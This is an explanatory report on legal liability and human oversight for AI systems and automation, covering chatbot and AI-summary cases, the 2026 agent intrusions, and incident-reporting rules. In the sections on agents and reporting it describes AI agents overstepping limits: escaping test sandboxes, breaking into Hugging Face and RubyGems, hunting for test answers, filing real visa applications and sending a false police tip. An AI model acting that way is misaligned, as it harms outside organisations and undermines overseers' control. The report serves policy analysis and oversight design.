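In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people bring negligence claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a duty of care, and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the AI did, a court could have presumed that the breach caused it.

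The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and formally did so later that year. Its stated reason was that it foresaw no agreement between the governments and the European Parliament. Industry groups and some members of the parliament thought the AI Act and the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation at the time. Axel Voss, the member guiding the proposal through the parliament, objected that dropping it would leave victims with uncertain rights and benefit large technology companies.

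Voss had a point, because the two laws would have covered different harms. Suppose a hiring program unfairly rejects a qualified applicant, who loses a year's salary. The Product Liability Directive does not apply, because the applicant has no injury, damaged property or lost data. The careless party may also be the employer that used the program rather than the company that made it. The applicant must rely on national negligence law or rules against discrimination, without the help that the withdrawn proposal would have given.

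### Should the maker, the operator or the user pay?

The case for making the maker pay rests largely on its control over the product. A maker can fix a fault in a million cars with one update, while an owner cannot inspect the software. A manufacturers' trade association objects that the Tesla verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). No company can prevent every misuse, but a maker can foresee that drivers will look at their phones, and it can make the car monitor them or keep it from operating on unsuitable roads.

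The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) objects more narrowly that courts should not create a duty to add features that are not standard in the industry. Industry standards are useful evidence of what is practical, but if courts treated them as decisive, companies could avoid liability for an unsafe design simply because their competitors all used it.

Another reason to hold the maker liable is that liability gives it an incentive to make the car safer. Suppose a better driver-monitoring camera would cost $50 per car, or $50 million for a million cars, and would prevent $90 million of harm. A maker that pays for all the harm gains $40 million by fitting the camera. A maker that pays for only a third, which was Tesla's share in the Florida case, saves $30 million in damages and so loses $20 million overall. Drivers bear the other two-thirds, but they cannot redesign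 the car. Punitive damages can make up the difference, but they are so hard to predict that they may also deter a company that has done nothing wrong.

Drivers would still have reasons to be careful if the maker always paid, despite the common worry that they would not. They would risk their own lives and, in a supervised system, prosecution. The EU's rules also allow a court to reduce compensation for an injured person who was partly at fault, so under those rules McGee could not have expected full payment for injuries of his own.

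Business groups led by the Chamber warn that the Tesla verdict could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). Lawyers who represent injured people answer that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer designs (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The Chamber's concern is more serious when a new product is much safer than what it replaces. If human drivers would cause 100 crashes and driverless cars cause 20, the maker has to pay for the 20 but receives nothing for the 80 its cars prevented.

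Buyers might make up for this by paying the maker more. If each crash costs $1 million, owners of ordinary cars pay about $100 million through their insurance. Owners of driverless cars would need to cover only $20 million, through insurance or a higher car price, so they could pay the maker more and still save money. This works less well for a Level 2 system, whose owner must still pay for a human driver's mistakes.

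Operators such as robotaxi companies and delivery firms control maintenance, staffing and the decision to suspend a service, and they can easily insure a whole fleet. They object that they may understand the software no better than an ordinary owner does. That is a good reason to let them recover money from the maker, but it hardly justifies making an injured cyclist wait for compensation. Waymo avoids the problem because it develops the driving system and runs the service itself.

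When a car is driving itself, the case for making someone pay for harm is weakest for the user, who may have neither control nor warning. The case is stronger if the user overrides the system or ignores a clear request to take over. Even then, few users could pay for a serious injury themselves, so the victim depends on the user's insurance.

Britain and Germany protect victims by requiring insurance that pays before anyone has established who was at fault. But insurers may pay small claims, raise everyone's premiums and never pursue the maker, which then has less reason to fix the defect. However, an insurer with 400 similar claims can spread the $40,000 cost of software experts across them, at $100 each, and bring a case that a single cyclist could not afford.

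## Who is liable when an AI agent causes harm?

The victim of a car crash can usually find out who made the car and who insures it, but someone harmed by an AI agent may have more trouble. Several businesses may have helped build and run the agent, which can place orders, move money and enter the computers of companies that never agreed to deal with it. Courts have decided few such cases, and their clearest rulings so far concern simpler programs that only give people information.

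### When a program speaks for a company

In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the airline's chatbot, people who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the airline to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

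The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the case as negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customers reasonable care in what it told them, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on a wrong answer from its chatbot. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The phrase "separate legal entity" is Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline never explained, though later accounts often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part against another. He awarded CA$650.88 in damages.

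The decision does not bind other courts, and a better-prepared company might do better. Air Canada relied on its contract terms without giving the tribunal a copy.

In May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went further and treated text generated by Google's AI as Google's own statement. When people searched Google for a German publisher, autocomplete suggested adding the word for "scam". Google's AI summary then stated that the publisher was a scam, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies. None of the linked pages made that connection, and the first source listed did not mention the publisher.

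Google argued that it was only showing other people's content, and that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court replied that the summary made new claims in its own words, and that only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. The feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. If Google were not liable, the publisher would have had nobody to sue, since no website had made the false claims.

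The court issued an interim order that bars Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no compensation. German law does not require proof of carelessness for such an order, so the ruling does not settle when Google would owe damages. The court also did not decide whether Google must check a summary before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained and Google still had not checked. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

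In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) uses a 10% error rate to estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second. The estimate is too high because not every search produces a summary, but even 160 a second would be far more than people could review. Google would have to rely on automatic checks, such as comparing each summary with its sources, which the court thought was possible.

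### Agents that cross several companies

Moffatt had a screenshot of an answer on a company's website, but someone harmed by an AI agent may not know which company to start with. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, by a senior official at Singapore's government technology agency, gives the example of an AI personal assistant told to sign its user up for a class at midnight. It needs her data, but the server holding it is down for maintenance. The agent breaks in, gets the data, and leaks other people's personal information. Its records show that it would normally have checked with her first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

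The user didn't ask for anything unlawful. One company built the model, another may have built the tools around it, and a third may have sold the finished assistant. None of them had dealt with the people whose information leaked. Those people would need system logs, and perhaps training data, to find out whether the leak came from the model's training, a gap in the seller's safety rules or the user's instruction.

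Even good logs may not be enough to establish who is liable. Observer describes a future medical system in which one company's agent helps to diagnose a patient, another writes the prescription, and a pharmacy's agent checks and dispenses it. The patient gets the wrong drug. Each company may have a record of what its own agent did, but not of what the agents sent each other. If the prescribing agent logged 5 mg and the pharmacy's agent logged 50 mg, each company appears blameless by its own log. Companies also have little reason to record these exchanges, because the record could be used to blame them.

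### The intrusions of 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The evaluation organisation METR later found that about 700 agents carried out the attack and more than 1,200 used an unapproved message board to coordinate it.

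OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal test that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Semafor reported that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI has notified dozens of outside organisations about its agents' activities. Independent researchers also traced a May attack on the software package registry RubyGems to OpenAI's agents, and the company is investigating.

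Anthropic warned that its own models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

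In these tests the developer was also running the agents, so an outsider at least knows which company to pursue. If a customer had been running them, the developer and the customer could have blamed each other.

### Suing over an intrusion

A company whose systems an agent enters could sue for the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, and people whose data leaked might also have a claim. But the two suits against OpenAI that Dickinson Wright described in early November came from a non-profit and a state attorney general. The non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued under California's laws on computer access and unfair competition, and said that OpenAI could not escape the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, slowed development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards. Florida's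 attorney general sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and asked for an order restricting new models. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded documents on the incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, causation would seem fairly easy to prove, since OpenAI has said that its agents carried out the attack. A duty of care would be harder to prove, because the law does not make everyone responsible for protecting strangers. Whether a duty exists depends partly on whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. A company that prompts its models to attack computers can foresee that they might attack computers it did not intend them to.

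The seller of the class-booking assistant has a better defence. A Business Times article says nobody could have predicted that the assistant would break into a server. That was a reasonable view before July, but companies that deploy capable agents have now been publicly warned that some will break into systems to finish a task. A court might ask whether the seller had limited what the agent could access.

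Proving carelessness would depend on how OpenAI had isolated and monitored the test. Even if carelessness were proved, American courts often refuse to award compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases. Staff time spent investigating a break-in may count as such a loss unless the agents also damaged something.

Computer crime laws avoid some of these difficulties but require a guilty state of mind. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and lets a victim sue over losses of at least $5,000. It works well against a person who guesses a password to read someone else's email. OpenAI's engineers meant their agents to attack targets in a test, but there is no public evidence that anyone meant them to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agents that did so are not legal persons, and courts have no settled way to treat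 a program's aim as its owner's intention. The case against a company would be much stronger if it discovered an intrusion and let its agents continue.

### New laws and proposals

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to fill this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes different tests for operators and developers. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would face civil and criminal liability for failing to build in reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop either of them.

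The standard for developers is close to negligence, which is unusual for a law that carries prison sentences. That standard would suit the Hugging Face case well, because OpenAI was testing the ability that caused the harm. The dispute would then be over whether its safeguards were reasonable. The standard for operators is less clear. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known, serious risk, and a program may not know things in that sense, so courts would probably have to consider what the operator knew.

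The bill is not law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed it as a proposal on 18 November, beside a similar House bill, the CLAIM Act. This Congress ends in early January, and the bill's sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats will control the next Congress and some Republicans may support them, but President Trump has opposed measures that might hinder the industry.

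California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm by itself (PYMNTS, *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?*, 2026). Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would fail there. But the law does not by itself make anyone liable. A defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that another company was at fault, so a court could still find that nobody has to pay.

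Singapore has not chosen a liability rule for AI agents. In May 2026, a working group of lawyers and technologists convened by its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a discussion paper on the subject. A Business Times writer who recommends the paper opposes making companies pay regardless of fault. He argues that companies would have no reason to test their agents, because one that tested thoroughly would face the same liability as one that released a half-finished product.

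This objection is weak because a company that pays for all the harm saves money by preventing it, as with the carmaker deciding whether to fit a better camera. A stronger objection is that strict liability could make a company pay for errors that only its customers could have prevented.

### A bakery buys too many almonds

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to buy ingredients. A software company built the agent on a large developer's model. Every month the agent orders 400 kg of almonds at $12 a kilogram. Then the supplier emails that it now sells almonds only in 25 kg bags. The agent should order 16 bags, but it misreads the message and orders 400. The bill is $120,000 instead of $4,800. The bakery can resell the extra 9,600 kg for only $7 a kilogram, so it loses $48,000, more than it earns in a year.

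The bakery might first try to cancel the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, a contract made by an "electronic agent" can be binding even if no human reviewed it. But the ordinary rules on mistakes still apply, and a court may release a buyer from a contract if the seller knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer had made a serious mistake. An order 25 times the usual size should have made the supplier suspicious.

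This argument is harder to make if the supplier's own software accepted the order and nobody saw it. In Quoine v B2C2, a trading program made cryptocurrency deals at about 250 times the market rate because of a glitch on the trading platform. The platform reversed the deals, but Singapore's highest court held in 2020 that they were binding. The court looked at what the programmer had known and intended, which made sense because the program did exactly what its instructions required. That approach may be harder to apply to the supplier's agent, because the people who built it may never have thought about almonds.

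If the order stands, the outcome depends partly on how the law classifies the agent. The table also shows the outcome if the agent had instead broken into the supplier's server to find a price list and damaged files there.

| The agent as | Who bears the $48,000 loss | Who pays for the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery's tool | The bakery | The bakery, if it used the agent carelessly |
| Something like an employee | The bakery, unless the supplier should have doubted the agent's authority | The bakery, even if it was careful |
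| A product | Usually still the bakery | The software company or developer, if the agent was defective |

The tool view is closest to existing American law. According to Dickinson Wright, the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. The rule is simple and gives the bakery a reason to set a spending limit. It is less fair when the user could not have foreseen the error. It may also leave harmed strangers without compensation, because the user of a tool is normally liable only for accidents that reasonable care would have prevented.

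Schneier prefers to compare AI agents with human staff. He argues that if a company would be bound by a contract its human agent signed, it should be bound by one its AI agent makes. Otherwise companies would have a reason to replace people with machines to avoid liability. The argument is persuasive in the supplier's case, because the supplier shouldn't be worse off when the bakery replaces a clerk with software.

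Comparing the agent to an employee also puts the bakery at a disadvantage, because an employer can interview, train and dismiss a clerk, but the bakery cannot retrain the model. An employer is liable only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would have to decide whether a person would have been at fault for doing what the agent did. Under the same comparison, the seller of the software could be liable as well as the businesses using it. In a case against Workday, which sells hiring software, a court let discrimination claims against the company proceed on the theory that its screening tool had acted as an agent of the employers using it.

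Hawley wants the law to treat agents mainly as products, though he would also hold users liable for reckless use, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. The argument for this view, as with cars, is that the developer controls the design. In a suit over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used an AI companion, a Florida judge let product claims against Character Technologies proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than what it said. The case settled in January 2026 without setting a precedent, and Observer notes that courts remain divided on whether software platforms are products.

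The bakery could argue that a well-designed purchasing agent would flag an order 25 times larger than usual. But product liability mainly covers injuries and damage to other property, and the bakery has lost only money. Companies also cannot claim under the European Union's new rules. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, describes another bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would classify AI systems as products. The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* has sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer", so it might give the bakery a claim that it now lacks.

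Courts can take different views for different purposes. A delivery van is both a product and its driver's tool, and an AI agent could likewise bind the bakery to a contract while the agent's maker remained liable for a dangerous design. In the almond example, the bakery and the software company could both have easily prevented the loss with a spending limit or a warning about unusual orders, so dividing the loss between them would be sensible.

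### Contract terms and insurance

The bakery's contract may prevent this division. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers, which it does not name, has changed its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the software company's terms also passed that risk on to the bakery, the bakery would probably bear the whole $48,000. Some sellers promise to reimburse customers for certain claims, but usually only up to a limit. If that limit were $3,000, equal to the annual fees, reimbursement would cover at most a sixteenth of this loss.

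Terms like these bind only the parties that agreed to them, so if the agent broke into the supplier's server, the supplier could still sue the provider. PYMNTS also quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, which expects courts to look closely at disclaimers by a company that designed or controlled the agent in practice.

Insurance may not cover the bakery's loss. A general liability policy typically covers injury or damage to other people, not a bad purchase by the insured business. Cyber insurance mainly covers attacks and data breaches, but the bakery's own software placed an order it had permission to place. Since January 2026, US insurers have also had standard wording they can use to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Munich Re and some underwriters at Lloyd's of London sell separate cover for AI errors, but a small bakery is unlikely to have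 bought it.

The bakery might have a better chance of cover for the break-in, because many cyber policies pay for claims by outsiders. But insurers commonly exclude deliberate illegal acts, so the bakery would have to argue that nobody intended the break-in. The same argument makes computer crime laws very hard to use against companies whose agents cause harm.

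## Which measures improve recovery and the sharing of responsibility?

A spending limit, which takes a few minutes to set, would have stopped the bakery's agent from buying 400 bags of almonds. Other measures take more work. Engineers have tested some of them on working systems, but the support for others comes from one industry's experience or from reasoning alone.

### Making failures obvious

The drifting sensor did so much damage because the plant seemed to be working perfectly. Bainbridge preferred obvious failures to gradual decline because they are easier for a supervisor to notice.

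She also wanted the automation to check for unusual movements in the process. The plant's controller kept the reading at 80°C by gradually letting in less cooling water, so an alarm for unusual valve positions might have exposed the drift. A second thermometer would reveal it more directly. If an alarm sounded whenever two sensors differed by 2°C, a drift of one degree a month would set it off after two months, ten months before the accident. A plant with three sensors needs this alarm too. Acting on the middle reading hides the first bad sensor, so without an alarm nobody will replace it before a second one fails.

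The main drawback is false alarms. Sensor readings sometimes differ for harmless reasons, and Bainbridge warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators. Stopping at every sign of trouble can also do more harm than the trouble itself, as when storage software shut down whole systems over minor errors. An obvious failure therefore needs a clear signal but not always a shutdown.

### Slower and reversible actions

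When a machine keeps repeating a mistake, the damage is roughly its speed multiplied by the time people take to stop it. An agent that wrongly closes 20 customer accounts a second will close 6,000 in five minutes, but only 50 if it is limited to ten a minute. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The losses averaged roughly $10 million a minute, so even a crude cap on trading could have prevented most of them.

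Bainbridge gave another reason to slow machines down. She argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them at a speed and by methods the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Some tasks, such as emergency braking, are too urgent to slow down. A good limit affects only unusual bursts of activity. After its outage, Amazon promised such a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove at once. Speed limits do not help when nobody notices an error, as with the plant's sensor, which was already drifting very slowly.

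Making actions reversible gives people time to correct mistakes. For example, a cloud provider can hide a deleted database for 48 hours before erasing it. The delay has to be longer than people usually take to notice the loss, so a firm that checks its records monthly needs more than 48 hours. Longer delays require more storage and may conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased.

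A delay cannot reverse a drug dose that a patient has already received. For irreversible steps like this, Mitchell and colleagues recommend "action gating", in which the agent cannot continue until a person explicitly verifies the step. Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through, so gating probably works best when requests for verification are rare.

### Injecting faults

Engineers can test recovery code by deliberately causing failures, a practice called fault injection. They might fill a disk, corrupt a message or disconnect a server. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly shut down the company's live servers during working hours, when engineers were there to deal with the consequences.

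The study of storage systems suggests that testing recovery could help a lot, since simple tests could have reproduced most of the failures. But engineers inject only the faults they think of, and the result can depend on conditions during the test. Suppose they briefly cut the capacity of the service in the retry example while it was receiving 300 requests a second. It would recover, because 300 is below its safe threshold of 500, and they might wrongly conclude that it was also safe at its usual 700.

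Testing at 700 would reveal the problem but could cause a real outage. Engineers can reduce this risk by starting with a few servers and keeping a quick way to end the test.

Companies can also test their repairs after a failure. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate advanced AI agents. The agencies recommend replaying an incident to check that the new controls would have caught it. Controls that pass this test could still miss a different failure. The agencies also recommend confirming that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before the agents restart.

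### Practice for the people who take over

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If managers found that laughable, she wrote, they had to provide simulator practice. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions.

Simulators have the same limitation as fault injection, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general problem-solving strategies. Trainers can still simulate faults that the trainees don't know about.

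Research on airline pilots supports this emphasis on surprise and diagnosis. In 2013 Stephen Casner of NASA and colleagues gave 18 pilots three emergencies from their regular training. They responded well when each emergency arose in the familiar way, but less well and much less consistently when it came unexpectedly. In 2014 Casner's team tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments.

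These studies were small, but they suggest that Bainbridge was right to worry about operators losing cognitive skills and worried too much about their manual skills. The plant's operator might gain more from an hour of practice in working out which of two instruments is wrong than from an hour of turning the valve.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar exercises for people who oversee AI agents, such as regularly doing the underlying work without AI, but have not tested them. An hour of practice a week takes up 2.5% of a 40-hour week and is easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong for years. Bainbridge noted that, ironically, operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training because they get the least practice.

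### Planted errors

At many airports, software inserts an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Whether the screener flags the image or lets it pass, the software immediately reveals that it was a test.

People are known to miss more targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In later experiments, Wolfe's team gave people short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback. Afterward, people missed fewer targets even when targets were rare and there was no feedback. This was mainly because they were more willing to report a target, which also tends to produce more false alarms.

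Bainbridge, however, warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. The two positions are compatible because an X-ray machine only displays the bag, so a planted gun gives the screener no reason to doubt the machine. An error planted in an AI agent's work, however, looks like the agent's own. If the agent makes one real error in 1,000 outputs and a manager adds 20, the reviewer may conclude that the agent is wrong about 2% of the time and redo work that was fine. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too.

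Immediate feedback should solve most of this problem, since a reviewer who knows which 20 errors were planted can judge the agent by the one error it made itself. This is an inference from airport screening, because Wolfe's volunteers were not judging a machine's advice.

Planted errors have other limits. The employer must remove any that the reviewer misses before they do harm, and can plant only the kinds of error it anticipates. Daily scores are also unreliable. A reviewer who catches 80% of planted errors on average will catch between 13 and 19 out of 20 on most days. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, which is more sensible than punishing a reviewer for one low score.

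### Handling surges and stopping the system

Planted errors do not help when too many machines need attention at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. In the example of 3,000 cars, a company that always had the 300 remote agents needed for a city-wide problem would leave 250 of them idle on most days. Training other employees as a reserve would be cheaper, as would deciding in advance how long the queue can grow before the company suspends the service. But suspending the service strands passengers, and it works well only if the cars can reach a safe place by themselves.

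Someone must have the authority to stop an automated system. In Toyota's factories, any worker can pull a cord to call for help, and the production line stops if the team cannot fix the problem in time. An automated service can name one person on each shift who may stop it without asking permission. Naming two people may be worse, because each may wait for the other to act.

A person with authority to stop an automated service should sometimes stop it even when harm is unlikely. Suppose stopping costs $20,000 and continuing has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Continuing then costs $50,000 on average, so stopping is right even though 19 out of 20 such stops will prove unnecessary. If managers punish staff for those 19, staff will learn to wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

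### A test for the person who answers

Anyone who has to answer for a machine's decisions should have the time, information and authority to make those decisions properly. These requirements are a simpler version of the conditions for effective oversight, and they can also be used to judge whether it is fair to hold that person responsible.

Suppose a clerk at a benefits agency must approve 400 automated decisions in a seven-hour day, and the clerk's name appears on every letter. That leaves 63 seconds for each decision. If 20 cases are complicated and take 15 minutes each, the other 380 get about 19 seconds each. The clerk sees the program's recommendation and a one-line reason, but not the claimant's documents. The clerk may override the program, but each override requires a ten-minute form, and a manager questions anyone who overrides more than eight decisions a day.

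The job fails on all three counts. The agency could redesign it by sending the clerk only the decisions that refuse or reduce a benefit, which in this example number 40 a day:

| What the clerk needs | The job now | The redesigned job |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 63 seconds per decision | About ten minutes per decision |
| Information | A recommendation and a one-line reason | The claimant's documents and the data that the program used |
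| Authority | Overrides take ten minutes and attract criticism | The clerk can change or delay any decision without a penalty |

The other 360 claimants would receive what they asked for without a human check. Some of those payments would be wrong, so the agency would need to check a random sample and accept some losses. Spending ten minutes on each of the 400 decisions would require ten clerks instead of one.

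Until the agency changes the job, the official who set the quota should answer for errors the clerk had no realistic chance of catching. The clerk would still answer for approving an obviously wrong decision. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting a machine's output quickly, so the official should not set a new target that undoes the redesign. Passing the test doesn't guarantee good decisions, because automation bias also affects people who have plenty of time.

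### Independent investigation and preserved logs

After the Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB could explain what the car had detected and what Uber's managers had neglected. It has the legal power to obtain records, and it neither regulates car companies nor competes with them. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how aviation separates the companies that fly aircraft from the regulators and the accident investigators. It argues that without this separation, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them.

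The US National Transportation Safety Board can recommend changes but cannot order them. US law also keeps its conclusions about the cause of an accident out of civil trials, which helps to stop people treating an inquiry as preparation for a lawsuit. Victims can still use its investigators' factual findings in court.

Flying has become much safer over the decades that countries have investigated accidents this way. Aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say exactly how much the investigations contributed. Investigations are also slow. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on the Tempe crash, but a company with a dangerous product may need to act within hours.

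Investigators depend on records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends keeping logs of an agent's activity, documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent used. The October guidance adds that logs should record the time of each action, resist tampering and include actions that the system blocked.

Companies need to keep these logs for a long time, because some incidents come to light slowly. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody at the company noticed for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have no record of such an incident left to study. But logs can contain users' private messages and documents, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues,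 2026) notes that keeping them raises privacy concerns.

### Confidential reporting and just culture

Accident investigators learn mostly from harm that has already happened. Near misses can teach some of the same lessons earlier, but often only the people who made the mistakes know about them.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential reports of aviation incidents for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina explains why he used this system. Another transmission had drowned out part of an instruction from air traffic control, so he thought he had permission to enter a restricted area and flew through a corner of it. He reported his mistake because NASA would protect his identity and had no power to punish him, and because reporting promptly gave him limited immunity for an accidental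 violation. Other pilots can read the lessons without learning who made the mistake.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries. They found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability, because people are reluctant to send candid reports to a body that may fine them. They cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. The rate may be much lower for embarrassing mistakes, since a pilot who reports hitting an animal has little fault to admit.

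Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews after an outage for similar reasons. Staff explain what they knew at the time and why their actions seemed sensible, which helps counter hindsight bias. These reviews can go wrong if they protect managers from scrutiny. At the chemical plant, a review would still need to record who cancelled the sensor checks and why.

Supporters of "just culture" say it protects honest mistakes but not recklessness or deliberate harm. This is their reply to the objection that people will be less careful if nobody blames them. An operator who misread a crowded screen would not be punished, for instance, but a manager who knowingly cancelled the checks could be. Punishing the operator does little to prevent the mistake, because nobody chooses to misread a screen, and it gives the operator a reason to hide it.

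European aviation law works on this principle. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes how the law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with just culture and the removal of names from reports. This shows that people can be required to report and still be treated leniently when they do, but it does not show whether leniency affects how careful they are.

Deciding what counts as reckless is harder. Hollnagel and Dekker point to evidence that breaking a procedure in an unusual situation can be safer than following it, so breaking a rule does not by itself show recklessness. An employer may also be tempted to call a worker reckless to protect itself, so it would be better for someone outside the company to decide.

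### AI incident reporting in late 2026

By early December 2026, AI had some compulsory reporting but no equivalent of aviation's protected reports or independent investigators. The main reporting laws have different triggers and deadlines:

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths and other serious harm, including to infrastructure, property or fundamental rights | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
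| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, as California defines them | 72 or 24 hours |

The New York deadlines come from National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will also require independent safety audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

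These laws mostly concern harm that has already occurred. Article 73 leaves out near misses. California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, but only if the deception happens outside certain tests and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the state's threshold. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI.

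The October guidance begins to fill this gap. It covers significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that break its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody else. It also invites voluntary reports of near misses. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real website and eventually filed 20 incomplete visa applications. A White House task force has since said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and an official is designing a process for this.

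The closest imitation of NASA's system is only a proposal. In August an industry alliance published a draft for SAFE, a confidential exchange for reports of AI incidents and near misses. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names the NASA system as a model. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers", according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Accascina objects that no public body like NASA would hold the reports. He also wants the lessons to be public by default, because developers outside the group could otherwise repeat mistakes that its members already understand.

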